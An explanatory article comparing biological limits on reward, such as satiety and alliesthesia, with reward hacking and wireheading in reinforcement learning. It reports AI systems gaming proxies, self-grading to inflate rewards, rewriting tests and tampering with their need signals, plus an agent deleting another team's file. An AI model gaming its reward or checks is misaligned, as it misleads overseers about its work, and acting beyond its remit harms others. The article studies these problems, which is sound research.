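# Biological safeguards against reward hijacking and their analogues in machine learning

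## How rewards are hijacked, in animals and in machines

A reward is the signal that evolution or training has shaped a learner to seek. It may be a taste or a feeling in an animal, and it is a number in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. It is usually a proxy reward, a measurable signal that normally accompanies the real benefit. Natural selection favours survival and offspring, which no animal can sense directly, and a developer wants good answers, which no computer can measure directly. Reward hijacking happens when the learner obtains the signal without the benefit.

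Animals have mechanisms that weaken a reward when it comes too often or too easily. Food loses its appeal after a large meal, and a drug loses some of its effect after many doses. Machine learning has methods that look similar. How similar they are, and whether they reduce hijacking, depends on what each mechanism responds to and what it changes.

Sweetness is a proxy of this kind. According to the review *Disrupting the Gut–Brain Axis*, people evolved a liking for sweet foods because sweetness reliably signalled energy, as it does in fruit and honey. A calorie-free sweetener activates the same taste receptor but provides little or no energy. With sugar, nutrient signals from the gut follow the taste, and repeated pairing may teach the eater what to expect from a given taste. Sweeteners weaken that pairing, but it is less certain whether this changes appetite. *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners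 Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?*, a 2026 review, calls the idea plausible but finds that its support comes largely from experimental and animal data.

A chatbot's reward has the same structure. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers show people pairs of answers, record which they prefer, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model's score serves as the reward. If people tended to prefer longer answers because they contained more information, length alone may come to raise the score, and the chatbot can then earn reward by padding its answers.

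### The electrode and the lever

The best-known case of reward hijacking in an animal began with a misplaced electrode. In the early 1950s, James Olds, a postdoctoral researcher at McGill University, meant to stimulate a midbrain region involved in sleep. In one rat the electrode landed in a different pathway, and the animal kept returning to the corner of the box where it had received the current. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, described the effect as reinforcement, meaning that the current worked as a reward.

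*James Olds* (Thompson, 1999), a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, reprints Olds's account of his tests of electrical brain stimulation in rats. Olds withheld food from a rat for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped maze with mash at both ends. The rat received stimulation halfway down the right arm, where it stopped every time and never went on to the food. Another rat, given a lever that switched on the current, pressed it about once every five seconds. When the experimenter cut the power after half an hour, the rat pressed about seven more times and fell asleep. In later work, rats with electrodes in parts of the hypothalamus pressed 2,000 times an hour.

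In the first lever experiment, the rat slept soon after the current stopped, so retellings in which the rats forget to eat and sleep, though common, are too strong for that experiment. They fit later experiments better. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, a paper on the same reward pathway, notes that rats with continuous access may press for 24 hours or more, until they drop from exhaustion. The current bypasses the tongue and gut, which would have registered a meal, and nothing like fullness ended the pressing in those sessions.

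The science-fiction writer Larry Niven coined the word "wirehead" in 1969 for people with such implants. AI researchers borrowed it, and "wireheading" now also refers to an artificial agent acting on its own reward channel.

### Farming and tampering

Artificial agents hijack rewards in two ways that call for different remedies. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The score was accurate, since the boat did hit the targets. The agent was farming, which means repeating a rewarded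 event in the world that does nothing for the task.

Tampering, or wireheading, means acting on the reward channel itself or on the state it reads. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) modified an existing grid-world task to make both farming and tampering possible. The agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It also has artificial needs that grow over time, and it earns extra reward whenever an event such as picking up an object relieves one of them. An agent can farm this reward by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up. Metoyer also gave some agents an action that set every need to zero. An agent that uses it is tampering, because it collects the reward for relief although nothing in the grid has changed.

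*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) divides tampering further by which part of the process the agent influences. The agent may change the reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a number. Some versions of Super Mario, for instance, have a bug that allows a particular sequence of moves to run arbitrary code, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. The agent may instead corrupt the information that goes into the program, as Metoyer's reset action does.

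The distinction between gaming and tampering affects how each can be fixed. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) argues that a better reward model can in principle cure the gaming of a badly specified reward, but calls it an open question whether this works in practice. Tampering bypasses or changes the reward model, so a more accurate one may not help. The two problems are not perfectly distinct, because if the reward function's inputs include the effects of tampering, its designer can penalize tampering like any other bad behaviour.

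### When a proxy is hackable

Reward hacking is reward hijacking by a trained system that exploits a flaw in its proxy reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the flaw. It concerns policies, a policy being the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Write J for the average total reward that a policy earns. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

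J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Switching policies can raise the score on a measure while worsening what the measure stands for.

One example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room at one point. If the proxy reward counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, it is safe as long as the robot follows fixed plans, because no plan scores higher on it than another while cleaning fewer rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher on it than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, even though the owner values the second plan more.

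Even the safe proxy fails once the robot may act at random. Suppose one robot tosses a coin and cleans the attic on heads and nothing on tails. It averages half a point on both the proxy and the owner's true reward. Another robot always cleans the kitchen, which earns nothing on the proxy and one point from the owner. The proxy ranks the first robot higher, even though the second earns more from the owner. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if every randomized policy is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Average reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent does each thing. Randomizing lets those frequencies vary smoothly, so any real difference in the weights makes the two measures disagree about some pair of policies.

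Almost every practical proxy is therefore hackable in this sense, so the definition is a poor guide to which ones will cause trouble. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimizing a deliberately flawed proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) calls the earlier definition too restrictive and asks for a threshold instead. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states this version as two conditions. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, the behaviour from which training starts, and the policy that maximizes the proxy must earn less true reward than the reference policy did. This is closer to developers' worry that training has made the model worse.

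### How reinforcement learning trains a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its policy is the network itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. In each round of reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a batch of prompts, a scorer gives each answer a number, and an update makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable.

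The scorer may be a reward model r, which learns from people's choices. The usual recipe sets the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is a curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so a reward model's score has no natural zero. For mathematics and programming, developers often use an automatic checker instead, which compares the final answer with a known one or runs tests on the code. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, point out that such checkers look more robust than they are, because they reward the checkable result and ignore how the model reached it.

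The update does not use the raw reward. It uses the advantage, which in the simplest case is the reward minus a baseline:

A = r − b.

The baseline b may be a running average of recent rewards. An answer that scores 0.6 becomes more probable when the baseline is 0.4 and less probable when it is 0.8. (Neuroscientists describe a related quantity in the brain, the reward prediction error.)

Two methods that build on this idea recur in the literature on reward hacking. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) usually takes its baseline from an additional network that predicts how much reward to expect. It also limits the size of each update. For each token it computes the ratio ρ between the token's new probability and its probability before the update, and it maximizes the average of

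min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where "clip" holds the ratio within the stated range and ε is often 0.2. Once a token with a positive advantage has become 20 percent more probable, the formula offers nothing for pushing it further in that round.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the clipping and drops the extra network. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its distance from the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

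A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

If two answers out of eight pass a checker and score 1 while the rest score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. Many set-ups also subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from the reference policy, here the model before reinforcement learning.

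This arithmetic does not depend on how an answer received its score. If a valid proof and a fabricated one receive the same score, training strengthens both equally.

### Reward hacking in current models

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the information lost when many human requirements are combined into one score. Different behaviours then receive the same score, and strong optimization finds the easy ones. Their examples include padding, flattery, invented reasoning, and agents that rewrite the tests meant to check their code. Reward hijacking can also occur without weight updates. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) describes an automatic procedure that revised a model's instructions. One revision adopted the vocabulary that an AI judge favoured, and the pass rate on one of the judge's criteria rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the system's precision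 at identifying defects did not change.

Current models vary widely in how often they hack rewards. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) compared successive models on five sets of agent tasks and found that hacking generally became more common until the arrival of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The rates also depend on how many loopholes the tasks leave open. In December 2026 the safety firm Gray Swan published tests covering 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed 0.8 percent of the tests and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed 62.8 percent. Some developers have evidently made the behaviour rare in tests of this kind. In one of the scenarios, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file that another team was still using.

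The cleanest demonstration of tampering in language models is a small experiment in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026). Africa and Ting trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news articles under three conditions. In the control condition, the reward was an external measure of accuracy. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade didn't affect the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's own grade was the reward.

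If a grade of 1 is always available and honest work earns at most some amount r_task below 1, then awarding oneself full marks gives at least 1 − r_task more reward at that step without reducing later rewards. Llama's results on a summarization task matched this theoretical prediction. With self-grading, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy, measured by overlap with reference summaries, was about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20.

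Africa and Ting call the gap between grade and accuracy "grade inflation". It reached about 0.92 on summaries and about 0.20 on film reviews, where right and wrong are clearer. In the honest condition, where a high grade earned nothing, inflation on summaries was still about 0.55, so the link between grade and reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the 0.92. Self-grading did not always end useful work, as Mistral still reached an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while inflating its grades. The size of the effect may not carry over to frontier models, because both models are small by current standards and the exploit is very simple, but any system that sets its own reward has the same incentive.

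### What to ask of a safeguard

In an essay on wireheading that he calls speculative, Tomasik (2014) suggests two reasons animals might need limits on reward. A learner that never grew bored might exploit a single source until it died of exhaustion or dehydration. Extra food also adds less and less to an animal's chances of survival and reproduction, so the reward for it should fall too.

Calling satiety and similar mechanisms "safeguards" does not show that they evolved to prevent hijacking. The word describes an effect, and effects can be by-products. For example, a heartbeat helps a doctor make a diagnosis, but hearts did not evolve for that purpose. Satiety might limit hijacking merely because it stops an animal from overfilling its stomach or leaves time for other activities. Metoyer, who models artificial needs on hunger, uses the biology only as motivation and makes no claim about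 evolved rewards. A mechanism that evolved in response to ordinary meals may not work against an electrode or an addictive drug.

Three questions make the biological and the engineered mechanisms comparable.

1. **What signal sets it off?** In the boat race, a brake that responds to repetition would have caught the agent circling in the lagoon. One that responds to a high total score would have slowed an honest racer as well.
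2. **What does it change?** It may lower the reward itself, so that the third target pays less than the first. It may leave the reward alone and shrink the learning signal, such as the advantage. Or it may restrict the policy, whatever the rewards are.
3. **Can the agent reach that signal and set it itself?** Suppose that the game counted how often the boat had hit each target and paid less each time. The lagoon would soon lose its value, unless the boat had some way to set the counter back to zero.

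## How satiety lowers the value of a reward

As an animal eats, signals from its gut and fat stores quieten the neurons that drive hunger, and each mouthful becomes less rewarding than the last. The reward therefore depends on the state of the body as well as on the food. The boat race had no similar mechanism to keep count of the reward already collected.

### The feeding loop

Fat cells release the hormone leptin roughly in proportion to the fat they hold, so leptin levels in the blood follow the body's energy stores over days and weeks. The gut's signals change within a single meal. An empty stomach releases ghrelin, a hormone that increases hunger. As the stomach fills, it stretches and activates nerves that run to the brainstem. When nutrients reach the intestine, its lining releases several hormones that promote fullness, including GLP-1 (glucagon-like peptide-1), which also slows how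 quickly the stomach empties.

These signals influence the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that helps to regulate temperature, thirst and energy. A small group of cells there drives hunger. They are called AgRP neurons, after the agouti-related protein they release. Low leptin and high ghrelin increase their activity, while leptin and nutrients in the gut reduce it. When researchers activate these neurons artificially, a well-fed mouse starts to eat within minutes. Eating then raises the signals that normally reduce the neurons' activity, which completes a negative feedback loop. Mathematical models of drive, which the next section describes, treat hunger as a distance from a set point.

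In a hungry mouse, the activity of AgRP neurons drops within seconds of the animal seeing or smelling food, before digestion begins. In 2017 Nicholas Betley's laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania compared ordinary food with a calorie-free gel. The gel reduced the neurons' activity only briefly, whereas calories in the gut kept it low. The early drop is therefore a prediction of calories, and it soon reverses if the food has taste but provides no energy.

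Dopamine neurons in the midbrain respond to rewards, especially those that are better than expected. Active AgRP neurons increase the dopamine response to food, mostly through intermediate cells. The dopamine neurons also respond directly to leptin, which reduces their activity, and ghrelin, which raises it. The same food thus produces a smaller dopamine signal in a fed animal than in a hungry one. Sadaf Farooqi and colleagues found signs of this in two patients born unable to make leptin. After seven days of leptin treatment, the patients' striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine, responded differently to pictures of food, in a way consistent with food having become less rewarding.

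Changes in bodily state can alter behaviour without new learning. In a 2013 experiment, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge trained rats to expect a squirt of intensely salty water in the mouth when a lever appeared, and the rats learned to back away from the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to deplete the rats' sodium, a state these animals had never been in. The next time the lever appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it, before they had tasted salt in their new state. A learner that had only stored "this lever is bad" would have needed to taste the salt again before its behaviour changed. The rats' brains apparently combined what the lever predicted with what the body currently lacked.

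Satiety lowers the value of food without blocking eating. In *The nucleus accumbens shell regulates hedonic feeding via a rostral hotspot*, Marinescu, Kamal and colleagues (2026) offered condensed milk to mice that had already eaten their fill, and the mice still took it more than half the time. While they drank, a set of neurons towards the front of the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, became less active. Keeping those neurons active with light reduced licking in all 13 mice tested, while the same treatment further back had no significant effect. Mice avoided a chamber where they received the light at either site, so unpleasantness alone cannot explain why only stimulation at the front reduced licking. Circuits such as this one let a sated animal eat a treat it does not need for energy.

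### Three ways in which food loses its appeal

General satiety is the fall in appetite for food of any kind. It depends on the volume of food and the nutrients in the gut, and it develops during a meal and over the following hours.

Sensory-specific satiety mainly lowers the appeal of the food a person has just eaten, while other foods keep most of theirs. In 1981 the psychologist Barbara Rolls and colleagues asked 32 people to rate how much they liked the taste of eight foods. Each person then ate one of the foods for lunch and rated all eight again two minutes and twenty minutes after the meal. Liking fell more for the food they had eaten than for the other seven. In a second experiment, 24 people were given an unexpected second course. They ate more of it when it was a different food from the first, and the amount they ate matched the change in their ratings.

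The drop two minutes after lunch came too early for digestion to explain much of it, and digestion could not easily distinguish one food from another anyway. Sensory-specific satiety depends on taste, smell, texture and appearance, and it resembles habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. Because it limits each source of reward separately, an animal can get around it by switching among sources. In a related study by Rolls's group, people ate about a third more when their sandwiches came with four different fillings than when all had the same one.

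Alliesthesia is a change in how pleasant a stimulus feels depending on the state of the body. The French physiologist Michel Cabanac proposed the word in 1971. In his experiments, volunteers repeatedly tasted a sugar solution. Those who spat it out kept finding it pleasant, but those who swallowed it came to find it unpleasant as the sugar accumulated in the gut. The effect is not limited to food, since cool water on the hand is pleasant to someone who is overheated and unpleasant to someone who is cold.

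These effects overlap during a meal, but they respond to different things. Boredom with a flavour can begin in the mouth, while the alliesthesia Cabanac observed required the sugar to reach the stomach. Unlike the other two effects, alliesthesia can also turn a reward negative, which gives the animal a reason to stop. This is a stronger safeguard than a reward that shrinks towards zero, because an agent with nothing better to do may keep collecting a very small reward.

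### Stimulation that bypasses the loop

All of this regulation acts between the food and the dopamine neurons. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013) let mice stimulate these neurons directly. The researchers used a virus to put a light-sensitive channel into the dopamine neurons of eight mice, so that laser light from implanted fibres made the neurons fire. Four control mice received a fluorescent protein that does not make neurons fire in response to light. Pressing one lever delivered five seconds of light pulses at 50 per second, and pressing another did nothing. Although the mice were not hungry and received no food, those with the light-sensitive channel quickly learned to press the active lever, while the controls did not.

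To test for satiety, Rossi and colleagues gave the eight mice two one-hour sessions about five minutes apart. The mice did not press less in the second hour, although they should have if the stimulation had been filling in the way that food is. The researchers contrast this with pressing for food, which declines as an animal eats.

A plausible explanation is that fullness changes the inputs to the dopamine neurons so that food excites them less, whereas the laser makes them fire regardless of those inputs and puts nothing in the stomach that could reduce them. The experiment did not test this directly, since no group of mice worked for food under the same conditions and no mouse ate a large meal before its session. "Satiety" in this test meant an excess of stimulation. Eight animals are also too few to rule out a modest decline.

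Experiments at other sites show that electrical stimulation does not always bypass satiety completely. In 2000, Stephanie Fulton, Barbara Woodside and Peter Shizgal studied rats that pressed a lever for current in the hypothalamus. At some sites, the current became more rewarding when the rats were short of food and less rewarding after an infusion of leptin. Hunger therefore still affects some of the circuitry that carries an artificial reward, and the size of the effect depends on where the electrode is placed.

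Rossi's mice did not seek unlimited stimulation either. When the number of presses required for each stimulation rose from one to three and then to five, four mice pressed more and received about the same number of stimulations, which suggested to the researchers that the animals were regulating their rate of stimulation. When the requirement rose by five presses after every success, they soon pressed less. In another test, the laser stayed on for as long as a mouse held the lever down, and the mice held it for shorter and shorter periods over six sessions. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that dopamine firing feels good and that more of it feels better. Something other than satiety limited the animals' intake. Part of the limit was the apparatus, which withdrew the levers for five seconds after each press in the ordinary sessions. Other experiments have found mice that keep pressing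 even when they also receive shocks, a kind of compulsion associated with addiction.

### Do satiety drugs weaken other rewards?

Semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, activates the same receptors as GLP-1 but lasts for days in the body. Doctors prescribe it and related drugs for diabetes and obesity. Some patients reported losing interest in alcohol as well, and researchers began trials in people with drinking problems. These trials bear on whether strengthening a satiety signal also weakens rewards that the signal did not evolve to regulate.

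The largest effect so far comes from Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026), in *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*. They enrolled 108 people in Copenhagen who had both obesity and alcohol use disorder and wanted treatment. For 26 weeks, half received weekly semaglutide injections and half received a placebo, and everyone could attend up to ten sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. Both groups drank heavily on about 17 days in 30 at the start, and by the end this had fallen to about 5 days with semaglutide and 9 with placebo. After adjustment for each person's starting level, semaglutide reduced the share of heavy drinking days by 13.7 percentage points more than placebo, or about four days a month (95 percent confidence interval roughly 1.5 to 6.5 days). A blood marker of alcohol intake fell in the semaglutide group and did not change in the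 placebo group, so the result does not depend only on self-reported drinking.

Smaller trials found a narrower effect. Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, gave low doses of semaglutide or a placebo to 48 adults who were not seeking treatment. After eight weeks, participants could have their favourite alcoholic drink in a laboratory for two hours. Among the 25 with complete data, those on semaglutide drank less. In daily life, the semaglutide group also had fewer drinks per drinking day and less craving. They did not drink on fewer days, and their average number of drinks over all days was not significantly lower than in the placebo group.

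A third semaglutide trial, by Joseph Schacht and colleagues, tested tablets in 50 people for eight weeks. Its main measure was craving after participants held and smelled their preferred drink for three minutes. Psychiatric News' *Oral Semaglutide Shows Promise for Reducing Alcohol Consumption* (2026) reports no significant difference on that measure, though people taking the drug had fewer heavy drinking days and fewer drinks per drinking day. An older trial of a related drug, exenatide, in 127 patients found that it weakened the response of reward-related brain areas to pictures of alcohol but had no overall effect on heavy drinking, so a smaller brain response to a cue does not guarantee that people drink less.

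In these results, the drugs affect how much people drink on an occasion more clearly than whether they drink at all. *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking* (Singh and Das, 2026), an editorial on the trials, compares the effect to a brake on binges. This is roughly what one would expect of a satiety signal, which normally ends a meal.

Nausea could also explain the reduction in drinking. It affected 57 percent of Klausen's semaglutide group and 7 percent of the placebo group, and people who feel sick may drink less without finding alcohol any less rewarding. Klausen and colleagues think this unlikely, because the nausea was mostly temporary and the reduction in drinking lasted. But they did not measure stomach symptoms systematically, so they could not check whether the people who felt worst also cut down most. According to the review *Unconventional Applications of Semaglutide and Tirzepatide*,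 drugs of this type reduced rodents' alcohol intake without reducing how much water they drank or making them generally unwell. The drugs also made dopamine neurons in the midbrain less excitable.

Weight loss may also explain the drop in drinking. In Klausen's semaglutide group, people who lost more weight tended to reduce their heavy drinking more (the correlation had a magnitude of 0.40), but the placebo group showed no such relation. Only three people on semaglutide lost less than 2.5 kilograms, too few to show whether the drug works without weight loss. The medical reference service epocrates notes that drinking fell without weight loss in Schacht's trial. Expectations may matter too, because many patients can guess from their appetite which treatment they are getting. Five people in Klausen's placebo group left the trial after obtaining semaglutide elsewhere.

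Alcohol is also a weak test of the general question because it supplies energy. Klausen's patients initially drank an average of about 73 grams a day, which provides about 500 kilocalories. A signal that reduces appetite for calories might reduce drinking for that reason alone. The results for nicotine and cocaine, which provide no calories, are poorer.

Leggio and Simmons (2026), in *GLP-1–targeted therapies for alcohol and other substance use disorders*, describe three trials in smokers. Exenatide helped more people to stop smoking than a placebo did. Dulaglutide, another drug in the class, improved neither abstinence nor craving. Semaglutide reduced craving but not the number of cigarettes smoked. Researchers later examined drinking among participants in the dulaglutide trial. *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists and Alcohol Use Outcomes* reports that by week 12 their weekly alcohol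 intake was about 29 percent lower than with placebo. Dulaglutide therefore seems to have affected the response to alcohol, which contains calories, but not to nicotine, which doesn't. The drinking result comes from a secondary analysis, though, and the two semaglutide trials for alcohol had mixed results among smokers. Cigarette use fell faster with the drug among Hendershot's 13 smokers, but not among Klausen's 31.

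*Glucagon‐Like Peptide‐1 Receptor Agonists in Cocaine Use Disorder* describes a randomized study in which a single dose of exenatide reduced neither how much cocaine people took nor its subjective effects. Longer treatment may work differently. In *Chronic semaglutide treatment attenuates cue-induced reinstatement of cocaine-seeking*, Turner, Morales Pagán and colleagues (2026) found that 30 days of semaglutide weakened rats' urge to seek cocaine when a familiar cue appeared, but the treated rats responded more after a dose of cocaine itself. Opioids have been studied less, although Leggio and Simmons cite an unpublished pilot trial in which craving was lower with liraglutide.

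*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Evaluating the Role of GLP-1 Receptor Agonists* (Sarma, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) pooled five of the alcohol and smoking trials and found no significant benefit. This is weaker evidence against the drugs than it appears, because for alcohol the analysis counted days without drinking, the outcome semaglutide affects least, and its confidence interval ran from 18 fewer such days to 14 more. The paper also makes errors in describing the trials, such as listing about half of Hendershot's participants as men when 71 percent were women. The pooled result for smoking is more precise, at about half a cigarette fewer per day, and is compatible with no effect.

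Even where the drugs work, we may learn little from them about what ordinary satiety does. The enzyme DPP-4 destroys natural GLP-1 within minutes, and some diabetes medicines raise the body's own GLP-1 by blocking that enzyme. Leggio and Simmons note that these medicines do not reduce drinking or other drug use in mice, rats or people. They suggest that semaglutide and similar drugs succeed because they activate the GLP-1 receptor far more strongly than a meal can. If so, the natural signal does little to restrain drinking, and the drugs restrain it by making that signal much stronger than normal.

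Drugs can also act on the satiety signal directly. In 2019 Betley's laboratory found that alcohol and several drugs without nutritional value reduce the activity of AgRP neurons in mice, much as food does, while raising dopamine. Such a drug weakens a hungry animal's hunger signal without replenishing its energy stores. Taking it is close to the reset action in Metoyer's grid world, and lets the animal reach part of the loop's state without eating.

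These drugs strengthen satiety only while people take them. People who use them to lose weight often find that their appetite returns strongly when they stop, and Leggio and Simmons ask whether the desire for alcohol would do the same. Klausen and colleagues collected no drinking data after week 26, so their trial can't be used to tell.

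## Artificial agents with needs that can be filled

Homeostatic reinforcement learning gives an artificial agent internal variables that work like hunger or thirst, and rewards the agent for returning them to their preferred values. Food therefore brings less reward to a fed agent than to a hungry one. Metoyer found in two small grid worlds that an agent using a standard learning algorithm can still abandon its task, even though this reward rule limits the total reward it can collect and so appears to defend against hijacking.

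### Reward as a fall in drive

In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that animals learn whatever reduces their needs. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, put this idea into a form that a reinforcement learner can use. They describe the body as a list of variables h₁, h₂ and so on, such as blood sugar and temperature, each with a set point h*. The drive D measures how far the body is from its set points:

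D(h) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m),

where n and m are adjustable. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, likens the drive to an energy function with its minimum at the set point. The reward for anything that moves the body from h to h + k is the resulting fall in drive:

r = D(h) − D(h + k).

Suppose one variable has a set point of 10 and a current level of 6, and let n = 2 and m = 1, so that the drive is the squared distance from the set point. The drive starts at 16. One unit of food raises the level to 7 and lowers the drive to 9, so the reward is 7. The next three units give rewards of 5, 3 and 1. The fifth takes the level past the set point to 11, which raises the drive from 0 to 1, so the reward is −1.

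Keramati and Gutkin's model penalizes eating past the set point because drive measures distance from it in both directions. Many earlier models multiplied the value of food by the animal's hunger, so a bigger meal was always better for a hungry animal. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, a meal of four units gives an animal at level 6 the maximum reward, 16. A meal of eight units gives no reward because it leaves the animal as far above the set point as it was below, and anything larger gives a negative reward.

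If n is greater than m and both are above 1, a strong need also lowers the reward for satisfying an unrelated one. Keramati and Gutkin connect this with evidence that hunger suppresses sexual behaviour. With m = 1, as in the example, the needs add up without interacting.

Digestion takes time, but dopamine neurons respond to unexpected food at once. Keramati and Gutkin therefore assume that the brain computes reward from an estimate of the food's effect, based on taste and smell, while the body's internal state changes according to the actual effect. They cite a 1969 experiment by David McFarland in which thirsty birds learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth but showed no interest in a key that sent the same amount directly to the stomach. Water delivered either way was equally effective at making the birds stop drinking, so the reward came from the taste.

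### Why the total has a cap

Suppose an episode lasts T steps, and let D₀ be the drive at the start, D₁ the drive after one step, and so on. The rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T.

In this telescoping sum, every drive value between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel and leave the first minus the last. Since drive is never negative, the total reward from any behaviour is at most D₀.

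Metoyer's agents need to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need lies between 0 and 1 and starts every episode at 0.5. The set point is 0 and the drive is the sum of the squared needs, so an agent can collect at most 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 in reward. Needs cannot fall below 0, so nothing in this version corresponds to overeating. An agent that resets its needs to 0 on the first step collects the full 0.75 in that step.

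The needs then start to grow again. If they grow by 1/160 per step and nothing else relieves them, they return to 0.5 after 80 steps. The agent loses 0.75 in reward over those steps, and a second reset restores exactly that amount. Repeating a relieving event can therefore produce many positive rewards without increasing the total, because each one offsets an earlier loss.

Most reinforcement learning also discounts the future, counting a reward t steps away at γᵗ of its value, where γ is slightly below 1. The total becomes

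D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γ^(T−2)D_{T−1}) − γ^(T−1)D_T.

With discounting, the total reward is still capped at D₀, but every step spent in need lowers it. Without discounting, only the start and the end count, so an animal that starved all day and ate in the evening would score the same as one that ate in the morning. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, among paths ending at the set point, the path with the most discounted reward also has the least discounted drive. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) gives this equivalence as the reason drive reduction is suitable for reinforcement learning.

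The cap depends on computing the reward from the true state. If an animal at level 6 sips a calorie-free sweetener that tastes like one unit of food, the estimated fall in drive is 7, and so is the reward. Its level stays at 6, so the next sip also gives a reward of 7. The total reward has no limit until the animal learns that the taste is misleading. Keramati and Gutkin note that their proof holds only if the estimate is unbiased.

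Adding any other reward can also break the cap. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a fixed bonus p for very tasty food:

r = D(h) − D(h + k) + p.

In the one-variable example, let p = 4. At the set point of 10, the next unit of food gives a reward of 3, the second gives 1 and the third gives −1, so the animal stops at 12. In general, a bonus of p has the same effect as raising the set point by p/(2k). The bonus also adds 4 to the total reward for each unit eaten. Because the animal can eat more as its body uses up energy, the total has no limit over a long enough period.

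### An agent that can reset its needs

Metoyer's experiments test whether an agent with a capped reward stays on its task when it can collect that reward directly. The agents learned with PPO in two tasks, DoorKey and KeyCorridor. DoorKey has a key, a door and a goal, and allows 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, the agent has 270 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. The reward for success is 1 minus a small deduction for time, or about 0.98 for the shortest solution of a typical DoorKey layout. The agent sees its needs as well as its surroundings.

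In half of the comparison, Metoyer assigned the reset to the one action of the seven that normally does nothing. The DoorKey comparison tested two rates at which needs grew, each with and without advantage normalization (rescaling the advantages within each training batch). Each combination had 20 training runs with different random seeds. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded at least 90 percent of the time near the end of training.

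With the reset action, the agents solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs. Without it, they solved it in 71 of 80, and all nine failures were in one of the four combinations. They solved KeyCorridor in 0 of 20 runs with the reset action and 20 of 20 without it.

This happened although the reward favoured doing the task. An episode that ends without success can earn at most 0.75 in total, however often the agent resets its needs or picks things up. Metoyer found the shortest solution to each of 200 random layouts per task and calculated the reward it would earn. Wherever the agents had trained with the reset action, the best successful route earned at least 1.46 and included one or two resets. An agent that maximized its reward would therefore have tampered briefly and then finished the task. In Africa and Ting's self-grading experiment, by contrast, tampering earned the most reward.

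The calculation is more complicated when needs grow very fast. When they grew by 1/20 per step, the penalty for unmet needs reduced the return from the shortest DoorKey route to 0.75 or less on 35 layouts. Dropping the key once and picking it up again raised the return above the cap on all 35. Metoyer did not train agents with the reset action at that rate, so the main result does not depend on this fix.

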